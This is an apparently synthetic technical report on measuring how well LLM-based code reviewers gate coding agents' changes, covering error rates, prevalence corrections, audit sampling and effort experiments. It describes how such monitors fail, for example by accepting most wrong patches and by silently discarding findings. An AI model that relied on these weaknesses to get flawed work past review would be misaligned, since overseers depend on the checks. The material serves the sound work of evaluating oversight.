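# Measuring and Correcting the Decisions of Automated Code Reviewers in Agentic Coding Pipelines

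## What an automated reviewer decides and how it can be wrong

An automated code reviewer is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that examines proposed changes to a codebase before they are merged. Traditionally the author's colleagues did this, and in many projects they still do. But coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on their own, now write changes faster than people can read them. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that changes per developer at their company rose 51% in a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. A common response is to have a second model review the agent's changes. That helps only if the second model is usually right, so someone has to compare its decisions with how the changes turned out.

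### One change on its way into the codebase

Suppose a user reports that the export page of a web application crashes when there is nothing to export. An agent reads the report, edits two files and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change awaiting approval on sites such as GitHub (Meta calls it a "diff"). The project's tests then run, and if one fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again. If they all pass, the automated reviewer receives the user's report and the change. In many set-ups it also gets the rest of the code and permission to run it. The reviewer then returns a verdict, some findings, or both.

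A *verdict* is the decision to accept or reject the whole change. A *finding* is one problem that the reviewer reports, for instance that the page still crashes when the list is missing altogether. A change can have several findings or none. The sample code in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* requests both. The model must list its findings, each with a file location, a priority and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It must then choose "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect" and give that choice a separate score.

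A reviewer's verdict can contradict its findings. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 patches. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the feedback named the defect that made the patch wrong. Language models produced that count and no person checked it, and two of the three researchers work for a company that builds this kind of review gate. The result is still a good reason to score verdicts and findings separately.

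If the reviewer accepts a change, the pipeline merges it into the main codebase or waits for a person to agree. If the reviewer rejects it, the findings go back to the agent, which revises and resubmits, or the change goes to a person. The team and the product determine how much of this the reviewer controls. Anthropic's *Code Review* posts findings graded by severity and never approves or blocks anything, though a team can write a script that uses the number of serious findings to decide whether to stop the merge. GitHub's Copilot reviewer only comments by default. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a preview feature, off unless an administrator turns it on, that counts a Copilot approval toward the approvals a repository requires. New commits cancel the approval because it applied to the earlier version. Meta's reviewer both comments and decides,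 and some of the changes it accepts are merged without any person reading them.

Some reviews produce no usable verdict. Shen and colleagues ran 810 reviews, of which 15 were malformed. They treated these as non-acceptances, so a malformed review of a correct patch counted as a wrong rejection. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a weak reviewer could abstain and did so on 13 of the 85 held-out cases that reached it. Error rates from two studies are comparable only if both handle such cases the same way.

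### Where the right answers come from

A *label* is the measured outcome used to judge whether a verdict or finding is right or wrong. Several kinds of label are in use, which become available at very different times and each miss different things.

Hidden tests, which neither the agent nor the reviewer sees, give a label within minutes, but someone has to write them, so they appear mainly in benchmark studies. Shen and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues with tests that people had screened for fairness, and SWE-ABS, a stricter set of tests for the same issues. They found that the stricter tests reject 18.6% of the patches that pass the ordinary ones. Such a patch is called *plausible but wrong*. The SWE-ABS tests can also reject a correct patch, because they derive from the official fix and may check for something the issue never asked for.

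A passing test is also weaker evidence than a failing one. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* includes a trial of generated tests, each of which first had to fail on the unrepaired code. Rejecting a patch that failed the generated test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time, since one generated test covers far less behaviour than a project's full suite.

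The maintainers, the people who look after a project, can judge a change directly. Their time is limited, so researchers often rely on whether the pull request was merged, closed or abandoned, which is easy to record. Often, that outcome doesn't reflect a judgement of the change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites earlier work in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Of the 353 rejected agent pull requests read for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026), only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining third showed no visible reason.

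A merge can also mislead, because it doesn't show that the first version of a change was acceptable. Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 15.4% were merged only after a human reviewer had asked for revisions or added commits. An automated reviewer that rejected the first version of such a change may well have been right, but its decision would be scored as wrong if the merge were treated as the correct answer. Merging also depends on the kind of task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that changes to documentation and build files merged more easily than complex ones.

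The remaining labels become available after the merge. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days. A later fix touched at least one of the same files in 22.9% of cases, but human annotators and a language model examined the pairs and found that only 4.5% of the pull requests had a fix that repaired the merged change itself. Using file overlap as the label would therefore overstate the problem about fivefold. Half of the fixes came in the first week.

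A *revert* removes a merged change and is the closest thing to an admission of error. But refactoring and redesign also cause reverts, so *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not use them as a main outcome. Adams and colleagues add that some reverts are precautionary. Production incidents, which are failures that users or operators notice, appear later than other signs of error, if they appear at all. Engineers fix some regressions without declaring an incident, and when several changes land close together, it is hard to tell which one caused the failure.

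More importantly, these post-merge labels cover only merged code, since unmerged code can't cause an incident or need a revert. If the reviewer rejects a correct change and the agent gives up on it, no label appears. A team that watches only reverts and incidents will therefore learn about some of the reviewer's wrong acceptances but none of its wrong rejections.

Developers can also label individual findings. GitHub (2026) lets them close a Copilot comment as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect", and Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each comment. This feedback arrives quickly, but it covers only the problems the reviewer reported, not the defects it missed.

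### Counting the two errors

Once each verdict has a label, every change falls into one of four cells. In the invented example here, 200 of 1,000 incoming changes are wrong.

| | Label: correct | Label: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | Correct acceptance: 720 | False acceptance: 80 |
| **Reviewer rejects** | False rejection: 80 | Correct rejection: 120 |
| **All changes** | 800 | 200 |

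The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong changes that the reviewer accepts, here 80 of 200, or 40%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct changes that it rejects, here 80 of 800, or 10%. The denominator of each rate is a column total. The *base rate* is the share of incoming changes that are wrong, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%.

What a team lives with afterwards is the top row. The *correct share of accepted changes* is 720 out of 800, or 90%, against 80% had there been no reviewer. (The reviewer accepts exactly as many changes as there are correct ones, and a dashboard that tracked only the acceptance rate would look perfect. Eighty of the accepted changes are wrong all the same.)

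If the agent gets worse or its tasks get harder, so that half of the 1,000 changes are wrong, and the reviewer's two error rates stay the same, the reviewer accepts 450 of the 500 correct changes and 200 of the 500 wrong ones. Only 69% of the 650 accepted changes are then correct.

Odds make the arithmetic easier to see. Before review, the odds that a change is correct are 4 to 1 in the first case and 1 to 1 in the second. An acceptance multiplies those odds by a fixed number:

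(1 − false rejection rate) ÷ false acceptance rate = 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25

Odds of 4 to 1 therefore become 9 to 1, or 90%, and odds of 1 to 1 become 2.25 to 1, or 69%. The multiplier depends on the reviewer and the starting odds on the work it receives, though in practice the two are not quite independent, because a harder batch may contain subtler mistakes that also raise the reviewer's error rates. The invented figures are close to real ones. For Claude Opus 5.5 at its default effort setting, Shen and colleagues calculate a correct share of 90.9% when 16.7% of patches are wrong and 66.6% when half are.

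The multiplier also shows why one error rate isn't enough to judge a reviewer. On the held-out cases in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, a cascade of tests and a weak reviewer rejected 82% of the wrong patches and 84% of the correct patches that it decided on. It therefore accepted 16% of the correct patches and 18% of the wrong ones. Its multiplier is 0.16 ÷ 0.18, a little under 1, so a patch was slightly less likely to be correct if the cascade accepted it.

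Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match their labels, is a poor summary. In the first case it is 84%, barely better than the 80% a reviewer would score by accepting everything. Shen and colleagues prefer *balanced agreement*, the average of the share of wrong changes rejected and the share of correct changes accepted. It is 75% in both cases because it doesn't depend on the base rate. It weights the two errors equally, though they point out that for a review gate, accepting a wrong patch usually does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

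### One term with several meanings

Papers use different names for these errors, and some of the names have more than one meaning. Shen and colleagues call a wrong acceptance a "false success" and a wrong rejection a "false alarm". *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* uses "catch" for the share of wrong patches rejected and "over-rejection" for the false rejection rate. The most confusing term is "false positive", because its meaning depends on what a study counts as a positive result. It means a wrongly accepted patch if the positive result is "this patch is correct", and a spurious comment if the positive result is "here is a bug", which is how Anthropic uses the term. "False alarm" also varies in meaning. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, use it for a mistaken comment rather than a wrong rejection. From here on, this report uses *false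 acceptance* and *false rejection* only for verdicts, whatever terms a given paper uses.

For findings, the measures are *precision*, the share of reported findings that are real, and *recall*, the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. A review with one real finding and two false ones has a precision of one third, even if its verdict to reject the change is correct.

Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's reviewer, deliberately gave up some recall to gain precision, reasoning that developers stop using a noisy tool. They value showing a finding at the probability that it is correct times the harm it prevents, minus the effort of checking it, minus the probability that it is incorrect times the harm of a false alarm. If, to use invented figures, catching a real bug early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and the patience lost to a false alarm is equivalent to another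 20, the reviewer should show a finding only when it has a better than 37.5% chance of being real. For the automated checks they use while training a code-writing model, the same researchers want the opposite balance and accept more false alarms.

### Calibration, correctness and risk

A cut-off such as 37.5% is useful only if the reviewer's stated probabilities match how often it is wrong. This match is called *probability calibration*. If a reviewer is calibrated, about 10% of the changes to which it gives a 10% chance of being wrong are wrong. The format in OpenAI's guide requires a score between 0 and 1, but a score in that range is not necessarily calibrated. Calibration alone also doesn't make a reviewer useful. In the first example, a reviewer that gave every change a 20% chance of being wrong would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores could not distinguish one change from another.

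Engineers also use "calibration" to mean adjustment. Adams and colleagues use it for relaxing a threshold so that the safest 50% of changes qualify for automatic handling, up from the safest 25%. That threshold is a percentile, so it depends on how changes rank against each other and doesn't show how many in the safest half will fail. In this report, *recalibration* means this kind of adjustment, changing a reviewer's prompt or threshold so that its verdicts agree better with labels. It can work even if the reviewer never states a probability.

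Meta also applies its threshold to risk rather than correctness, using a Diff Risk Score that predicts how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. A change can be incorrect but nearly harmless, like a wrong label on an internal chart, or correct but dangerous until it has run for a while, like a rewrite of a payment system. Meta's language-model reviewer considers both correctness and risk. It disqualifies a change from automatic acceptance if it finds a bug, but also if the change is structurally large or looks laborious to review. A rejection often means that a person should read the change, not that the code is wrong. Scoring the reviewer against hidden tests would therefore count many false rejections where the policy had worked as intended. Incidents are a better measure for judgements of risk, but even with a low incident rate, many accepted changes could still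 be wrong in harmless ways.

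## Estimating error rates from a sample of checked verdicts

The 1,000-change example had a label for every change. In practice, teams have the reviewer's verdict on every change but properly check only a small share of them. If the reviewer accepts 80% of an agent's changes, the percentage that are correct can be far from 80%. Checking a couple of hundred well-chosen changes can correct much of the error in that estimate.

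### Why the acceptance rate is a biased estimate

Accepted changes are a mixture of correct ones that the reviewer recognised and wrong ones that it missed. Call the true share of correct changes *c*. Two properties of the reviewer then determine how many changes it accepts. Its *sensitivity*, q1, is the share of correct changes that it accepts, which is 1 minus the false rejection rate. Its *specificity*, q0, is the share of wrong changes that it rejects, which is 1 minus the false acceptance rate. The acceptance rate *p* is

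p = c × q1 + (1 − c) × (1 − q0)

The reviewer in the example has q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.6. If 80% of changes are correct, it accepts 0.72 + 0.08 = 80% of them. The acceptance rate matches the true rate only because the reviewer wrongly accepts 8% of changes and wrongly rejects another 8%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study the general case of one language model grading another's answers, and show that the two errors cancel when the share of correct answers is (1 − q0) ÷ (2 − q0 − q1). For this reviewer, that is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80%. The acceptance rate overstates the share of correct changes when the true share is below this point and understates it when the true share is above. The reviewer accepts 65% of changes when half are correct, and 87.5% when 95% are correct.

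The acceptance rate also understates changes in how often the agent is correct. Each extra point of *c* adds only q0 + q1 − 1 points to *p*, which is half a point for this reviewer. If the agent went from 80% correct to 50%, the acceptance rate would fall only from 80% to 65%.

### Correcting it

Solving the equation for *c* gives the correction:

c = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)

An acceptance rate of 0.8 gives 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and an acceptance rate of 0.65 gives 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5, as it should.

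The formula comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, pointed out that the share of people who test positive is "a bad estimate" of the share who have the disease, and showed how to correct it. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, which makes it far more accurate than the code reviewer in our example. With those values, the estimated prevalence drops to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV,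 one of whom tested positive.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this source of uncertainty. Suppose there are *n* verdicts, and that people have checked m1 changes that turned out correct and m0 that turned out wrong. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − c)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + c² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The first term shrinks as the reviewer processes more changes, but the other two shrink only when people check more of them. The researchers add one made-up success and one made-up failure to each checked group, and about two of each to the verdicts, before calculating the interval, to make it reliable in small samples. In their simulations with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals that treated the verdicts as labels almost never contained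 it.

For the example reviewer, 1,000 verdicts and 100 checked changes of each kind produce an interval of about 69–93%. A million more verdicts would narrow it only to 71–92%. If the team had instead checked 200 changes at random and ignored the reviewer, the interval would have been 74–85%.

Lee and colleagues compare the two uses of the same labels and find that correcting the model's verdicts helps only if the model is accurate enough. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above roughly 85% even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. For a code reviewer, the formula is useful mainly because a team that has measured q0 and q1 once can apply them to next month's acceptance rate without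 checking any new verdicts, as long as the two rates still hold.

### Where the correction fails

The formula divides by q0 + q1 − 1, which is called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that is equally likely to accept a correct change and a wrong one. Edwards and colleagues explain that when J is 0, the acceptance rate is the same whatever the true share of correct changes, so the share cannot be recovered from it. The corrected estimate becomes unreliable well before J reaches 0. The cascade in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* accepted correct and wrong patches almost equally often, giving it a J of −0.02. At that value, a difference of half a percentage point in the acceptance rate moves the corrected estimate by 25 percentage points.

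The formula sometimes returns an impossible answer, which is a useful warning. If the example reviewer accepted only 35% of a batch, the corrected share would be −10%. A reviewer that accepts 40% of wrong changes and 90% of correct ones should accept at least 40% of any batch, so unless the shortfall is due to sampling noise, the assumed error rates must be wrong for that batch.

No correction can help with a reviewer that never objects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a language model checking the conversations of transaction agents in production flagged no defects in one batch, while human review confirmed 23. With zero flags, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less. The formula's inputs also need to count the same units. In the same paper, the model's recall of about 20% counted distinct patterns of defect, whereas the flags counted individual turns of conversation, so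 using that recall to correct the flag rate gives only a rough order of magnitude. In code review, the equivalent mistake would be to correct a rate of rejected changes with a recall measured on findings.

Error rates borrowed from another population are more dangerous because the corrected result can look plausible. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the base rate changes, provided that the judge's error rates on correct and wrong answers stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when they don't. Language models graded the answers of two others, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge and a single set of error rates shared between the two models, the correction put Gemma 33 points behind,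 with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The raw verdicts put it 13 points behind, so the correction made the estimate worse.

This happened because the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval more than 100 points wide. The test used exam questions rather than patches, but a team that measures its reviewer on one coding agent's changes and then switches agents is also assuming that the error rates carry over. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, comparing the values before sharing any estimates across models, and making weaker claims when J is low.

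### The agreeableness problem

Low specificity is common. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, collected 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students and had 14 language models write feedback on them. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, which took about 200 hours for the five whose feedback had not been labelled before. About 7.5% of the labelled items were invalid, either because they were wrong or because they described code that wasn't there.

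Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of valid items but fewer than 25% of invalid ones, which the researchers call *agreeableness bias*. Their false rejection rates were therefore under 4% and their false acceptance rates over 75%. Such a judge would still agree with the human labels about nine times in ten because so few items were invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid items, 53.5%, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid ones. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not match those of current reviewers. The judges also assessed comments on beginners' code, which is closer to checking findings than to accepting patches.

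Using more judges helped less than one might hope. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid items. Letting any four judges veto an item raised that to 30.9%, but more than a quarter of the invalid items got past every judge, so no voting rule could catch them.

Jain and colleagues therefore corrected the totals instead. They assumed that each judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model's feedback, and wrote the acceptance-rate equation for each pairing of a model with a judge. This gives 196 observed acceptance rates and 42 unknowns, which are the share of valid feedback for each of the 14 models and the sensitivity and specificity of each judge. A regression finds the values that best reproduce the observations while staying close to the human labels. With no labels, the worst error in a model's estimated share was 15.8 points, because the fit reproduced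 the judges' leniency. With labels for five models, the error on the remaining one averaged 1.2 points.

That result is good, but the rates were easy to estimate because the six labelled models all produced between 86.5% and 95.4% valid feedback. Guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have missed by only 2.3 points on average. The regression also assumes that a judge is equally good on every model's work. That assumption failed for Fiedler, and six fairly similar models are a weak test of it.

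### What a check of accepted changes leaves out

A team needs q0 and q1 for its own reviewer, and it can't determine them by checking only the code it has merged. Suppose it checks 100 of the 800 accepted changes and finds 10 wrong. It can then estimate that about 80 of the 800 are wrong and 720, or 90%, are correct. It still knows neither error rate, because the denominator of each includes some of the 200 changes that the reviewer rejected. The table gives both rates for three possible numbers of correct changes among those 200.

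| Correct changes among the 200 rejected | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 of 280, or 29% | 0 of 720, or 0% |
| 80 | 80 of 200, or 40% | 80 of 800, or 10% |
| 200 | 80 of 80, or 100% | 200 of 920, or 22% |

The reviewer in the bottom row has accepted every wrong change and rejected only correct ones. An audit of its acceptances would give the same result as for the other two, even if it checked all 800. Labels that appear only after a merge, such as reverts and incidents, have the same limitation because they don't cover rejected changes.

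Medical researchers know this problem well. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that doctors usually apply the confirmatory procedure only to people with a positive result. Software teams have less excuse for checking only one kind of verdict, since a rejected change is still on its branch and anyone can run stronger tests on it or read it again.

### Rebuilding the ledger from two samples

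If the team also checks 100 of the 200 rejected changes and finds that 40 were correct, it can estimate the whole table of outcomes.

| | Checked | Found correct | Found wrong | Each check stands for | Estimated correct | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **800 accepted** | 100 | 90 | 10 | 8 changes | 720 | 80 |
| **200 rejected** | 100 | 40 | 60 | 2 changes | 80 | 120 |

This recovers the false acceptance rate of 40% and the false rejection rate of 10%.

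The column of multipliers is easy to forget, but omitting it greatly changes the estimates. Without it, the 200 checks would give a false acceptance rate of 10 out of 70, or 14%, and a false rejection rate of 40 out of 130, or 31%. A lenient reviewer would look strict only because the team checked half of the rejections and an eighth of the acceptances.

In general, each checked change gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of selection. If a team checks every change to its payment code and one in twenty of the rest, the checked payment changes each get a weight of 1 and the other checked changes a weight of 20. The method works for any mix of sampling rates as long as the team records the rates, picks at random within each group and gives every change some chance of selection. Edwards and colleagues use a similar method for missing data. Nineteen of the 244 pregnant participants in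 their survey refused the HIV test, so the researchers gave more weight to tested participants who resembled those who refused.

Two hundred checks leave the two error rates with very different precision. A rough 95% interval for the false rejection rate runs from 8% to 12%, but for the false acceptance rate it runs from 25% to 55%. The second is so wide because it depends on just 10 wrong acceptances, each of which stands for eight. Moving 50 checks from the rejected pile to the accepted one would narrow it a little, to about 13 points either side, and widen the other interval to about 3. Since the false acceptance rate is usually the more worrying of the two, that is probably a good trade. (Lee and colleagues have a formula for dividing up the labels, but it requires choosing changes by whether they are correct. A pipeline knows only the verdict until someone has done the check.)

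The ledger gives 80% as the overall share of correct changes, with an interval of about 5 points either side, less than half the width of the correction formula's interval from the same number of labels. But its findings can't be reused when the overall share of correct changes shifts. Suppose half of next month's changes are wrong and the reviewer's error rates stay the same, so that it accepts 650 of 1,000. Reusing this month's finding that 90% of accepted changes and 40% of rejected changes are correct would give 725 correct changes, when there are really 500. The correction formula gives 500 from the same acceptance rate. A team that audits only occasionally should therefore reuse the error rates, not the shares of correct changes among acceptances and rejections.

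*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to combine many verdicts with few labels. The team checks a random sample of changes, regardless of verdict, and compares the share the reviewer accepted with the share labeled correct. It then corrects the overall acceptance rate by the difference. In next month's batch, a typical sample of 200 would contain 40 wrong changes that the reviewer accepted and 10 correct ones that it rejected. The sample's acceptance rate would be too high by 30 in 200, or 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from the overall acceptance rate of 65% gives an estimate that 50% of the changes are correct.

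A refined version called PPI++ relies less on the verdicts when they are less informative. With a useless reviewer, it falls back on the average of the checked sample, whereas the Rogan-Gladen estimate would become unstable. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPI++ also gives more precise estimates when there are only two outcomes. In Fiedler's own biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5, and the interval excluded the true value. PPI++ also needs new labels for each agent, so it saves less checking than the Rogan-Gladen correction is meant to.

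### When the audit finds nothing wrong

An audit of a good reviewer on easy work may find no errors. The observed error rate is then zero, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero too, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known exactly. The audit can still put an upper bound on the true rate. If 1% of accepted changes were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random checks would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 1% is an approximate 95% upper bound. More generally, after *n* checks with no errors, the bound is about 3 ÷ *n*, which is known as the *rule of three*.

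The Wilson interval, another standard method, gives an upper limit of 1.3% for the same 300 checks. The two methods differ mainly because the rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while a Wilson interval splits it between two. A report can use either method as long as it names which one. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, a small single-author preprint on AI code review, Kwon (2026) found no wrong claims among 178 and gives a "rule-of-three" value of 2.1%. That is the Wilson value; the rule of three gives 1.7%.

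If the team sampled acceptances, the bound applies to the share of accepted changes that are wrong. A bound of 1% on 800 acceptances allows for 8 wrong ones. If the reviewer also correctly rejected 120 changes, it could have accepted 8 of 128 bad changes, a false acceptance rate of about 6%. A small audit gives only a loose bound. Twelve checks that find no errors are compatible with an error rate of 25%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no errors.

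### Repeated checks of the same thing

These intervals all treat the checks as independent, but often they aren't. An agent may submit three attempts at one task, or a benchmark may run a reviewer three times on each patch, and results for the same task or patch tend to agree. If 300 clean checks came from 100 tasks with three near-identical attempts each, the upper bound would be closer to 3% than to 1%.

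In a preprint, Kwon planted a defect in each of eight source files and ran several review pipelines on every file three times, for 24 runs per pipeline. A pipeline in which two models each reviewed the file twice named the planted defect in 22 runs, while a single-pass pipeline named it in 14. Fisher's exact test, which treats the 24 runs as independent, gives p = 0.017. By this test, a gap this large would be unlikely if the two pipelines were equally good, and many papers would report it as significant.

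But the runs were far from independent. Four pipelines each reviewed eight files three times, and in 21 of the 32 sets of three runs, the pipeline either found the defect every time or missed it every time. When the runs are grouped by file, the two versions differ on only five files, and the version with the second pass did better on all five. If neither version were better, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would go the same way with probability 2/32, so the p-value rises to 0.0625. The same grouping raises the p-value for a comparison with an outside review tool from 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon had first described one of these contrasts as a real separation but withdrew the claim.

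The preprint is poor evidence about whether a second pass helps. Kwon wrote the test files and the scoring rule, and had seen the results when checking that rule. Two of the pipelines used identical prompts for their first pass and still found the defect in 15 and 20 of 24 runs, so chance may account for much of the gap. These problems don't affect the statistical point, which anyone can recompute from the counts for each file. Running the same eight files more often would not be enough for a proper test. Kwon estimates that one would need 12 to 25 files, depending on how often the better version wins.

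The *cluster bootstrap* is a convenient method for larger audits. It repeats the whole calculation many times on resampled groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to reviews of 82 scientific papers. Each of 10,000 rounds draws 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the material from each paper together. The round also redraws the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, to account for the uncertainty of estimating them from 164 hand-labelled examples, and then applies the Rogan-Gladen formula. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates is the 95% interval. An audit of code review would resample tasks or repositories instead of papers.

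### Findings that disappear before anyone counts them

An audit can also miss errors if the reviewer discards some of its findings before the sample is drawn. Many reviewers generate a list of possible findings and then filter it. Suppose one produces 20 candidates, of which 12 are real, and the filter removes 7 false findings and 3 real ones. The developer sees 9 real findings and 1 false one. The share of false findings has fallen from 40% to 10%, but that figure doesn't show that the filter also removed 3 real defects.

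Kwon points out that the reported error rate is the number of wrong findings kept divided by the number kept, so the denominator depends on which findings the system under test keeps. Kwon credits Chow's 1970 work for the broader principle that an error rate means little without the share of cases it covers. As a current example, Kwon cites a production review tool whose filter prompt includes a warning that removing a correct comment destroys a real finding without anyone learning of it. According to Kwon, the tool's code then deletes the filtered comments without keeping a list, a count or a log.

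Failed runs can distort the denominator too. The outside tool in Kwon's comparison returned nothing in 7 of its 24 runs. It found the planted defect in 9, which is 38% of all runs or 53% of those with any output. The first figure describes what a user would get, and the second is closer to how well the tool reviews when it works. An empty list from a crashed reviewer should not be counted as a finding that the code has no defects.

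Kwon's pipeline re-examines the findings it discarded before marking a run as complete. It would take less work to log every discarded finding and check a random sample of them alongside a sample of the findings that developers saw, using the same weights as for accepted and rejected changes.

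## Experiments on patches whose correctness is known

A team that audits its own reviewer has to work out which changes were wrong. Experimenters can instead collect code already known to be correct or wrong and have a model judge it. They can then calculate both error rates directly from the counts, without sampling weights or correction formulas. The published results look contradictory because some reviewers accept half of the wrong code and rarely reject correct code, while others do nearly the reverse.

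### Ninety patches, three models, three effort settings

Shen and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on current models. They took 90 patches for Django, a Python web framework, from coding agents' public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. All 90 pass the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 are wrong and 35 are correct according to the stricter SWE-ABS tests and a recheck that changed 11 labels.

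Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (from most to least expensive) each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. Effort is a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers, including how long it reasons and how many commands it runs.

The reviewer received the text of the issue and the Django repository with the patch applied. It could read files, run shell commands, and write and run its own tests. It had no internet access apart from its connection to the model, so it could not look up the official fix. The researchers also withheld both sets of scoring tests, the labels, the benchmark's hints and any messages from the agent that wrote the patch. The reviewer's instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. It could comment on style, security or performance, but these were not grounds for rejection.

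The researchers preregistered three hypotheses for Opus, filing them with a public registry before the main reviews began. They predicted that Opus would accept fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, that it would accept at most 15 percentage points more of them at medium than at high, and that medium would cost at least 30% less than high. They also wrote a plan for Sonnet and Haiku but never filed it, and after seeing the data they replaced its hypotheses with the three from the Opus study. The Sonnet and Haiku results are therefore exploratory. They justify another experiment, but the researchers could have chosen the analyses to suit the data.

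The review gate that Shen's company builds is part of Trust My Bot, an agent harness (software that runs coding agents and connects them to tools). Shen also paid about $51 for the model calls, and a Claude Opus 5.5 agent computed the statistics and drafted the paper. However, the data and analysis code are public, and the main result does little to promote review gates.

### What more effort bought

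| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review | Cost per extra wrong patch caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus, low** | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 | |
| **Opus, medium** | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 | $0.41 |
| **Opus, high** | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 | $2.30 |
| **Sonnet, low** | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 | |
| **Sonnet, medium** | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 | $0.12 |
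| **Sonnet, high** | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 | $0.30 |
| **Haiku, low** | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 | |
| **Haiku, medium** | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 | $0.02 |
| **Haiku, high** | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 | $0.05 |

The last column compares each setting with the one below it in effort, and the rejections include malformed reviews.

The first two Opus hypotheses held. High effort caught 13 wrong patches that low effort accepted, and the reverse happened once. Medium and high effort led to different decisions on 3 of the 55 wrong patches, and the 95% interval for the difference in their false acceptance rates ran from −6.5 to 10.8 percentage points, within the 15-point margin. The cost hypothesis failed because medium effort cost only 20% less than high.

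The smaller models got most of the benefit only at high effort. At medium effort, Haiku caught 8 more wrong patches than at low effort but also rejected 5 more correct ones, so its balanced agreement stayed at 58%. Its balanced agreement rose to 69% at high effort, compared with 74% for Opus at medium or high effort. Medium effort was 39% cheaper than high effort for Sonnet and 51% cheaper for Haiku, but the researchers could not show that it was about as accurate as high effort for either model.

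Part of the problem at low effort is that Opus did no visible reasoning before answering in 18 of its 90 reviews, and it accepted the patch every time. Twelve of those patches were correct. Accepting them lowered the false rejection rate without showing that Opus had checked anything, so its 6% rate at low effort probably overstates how well it recognizes correct patches.

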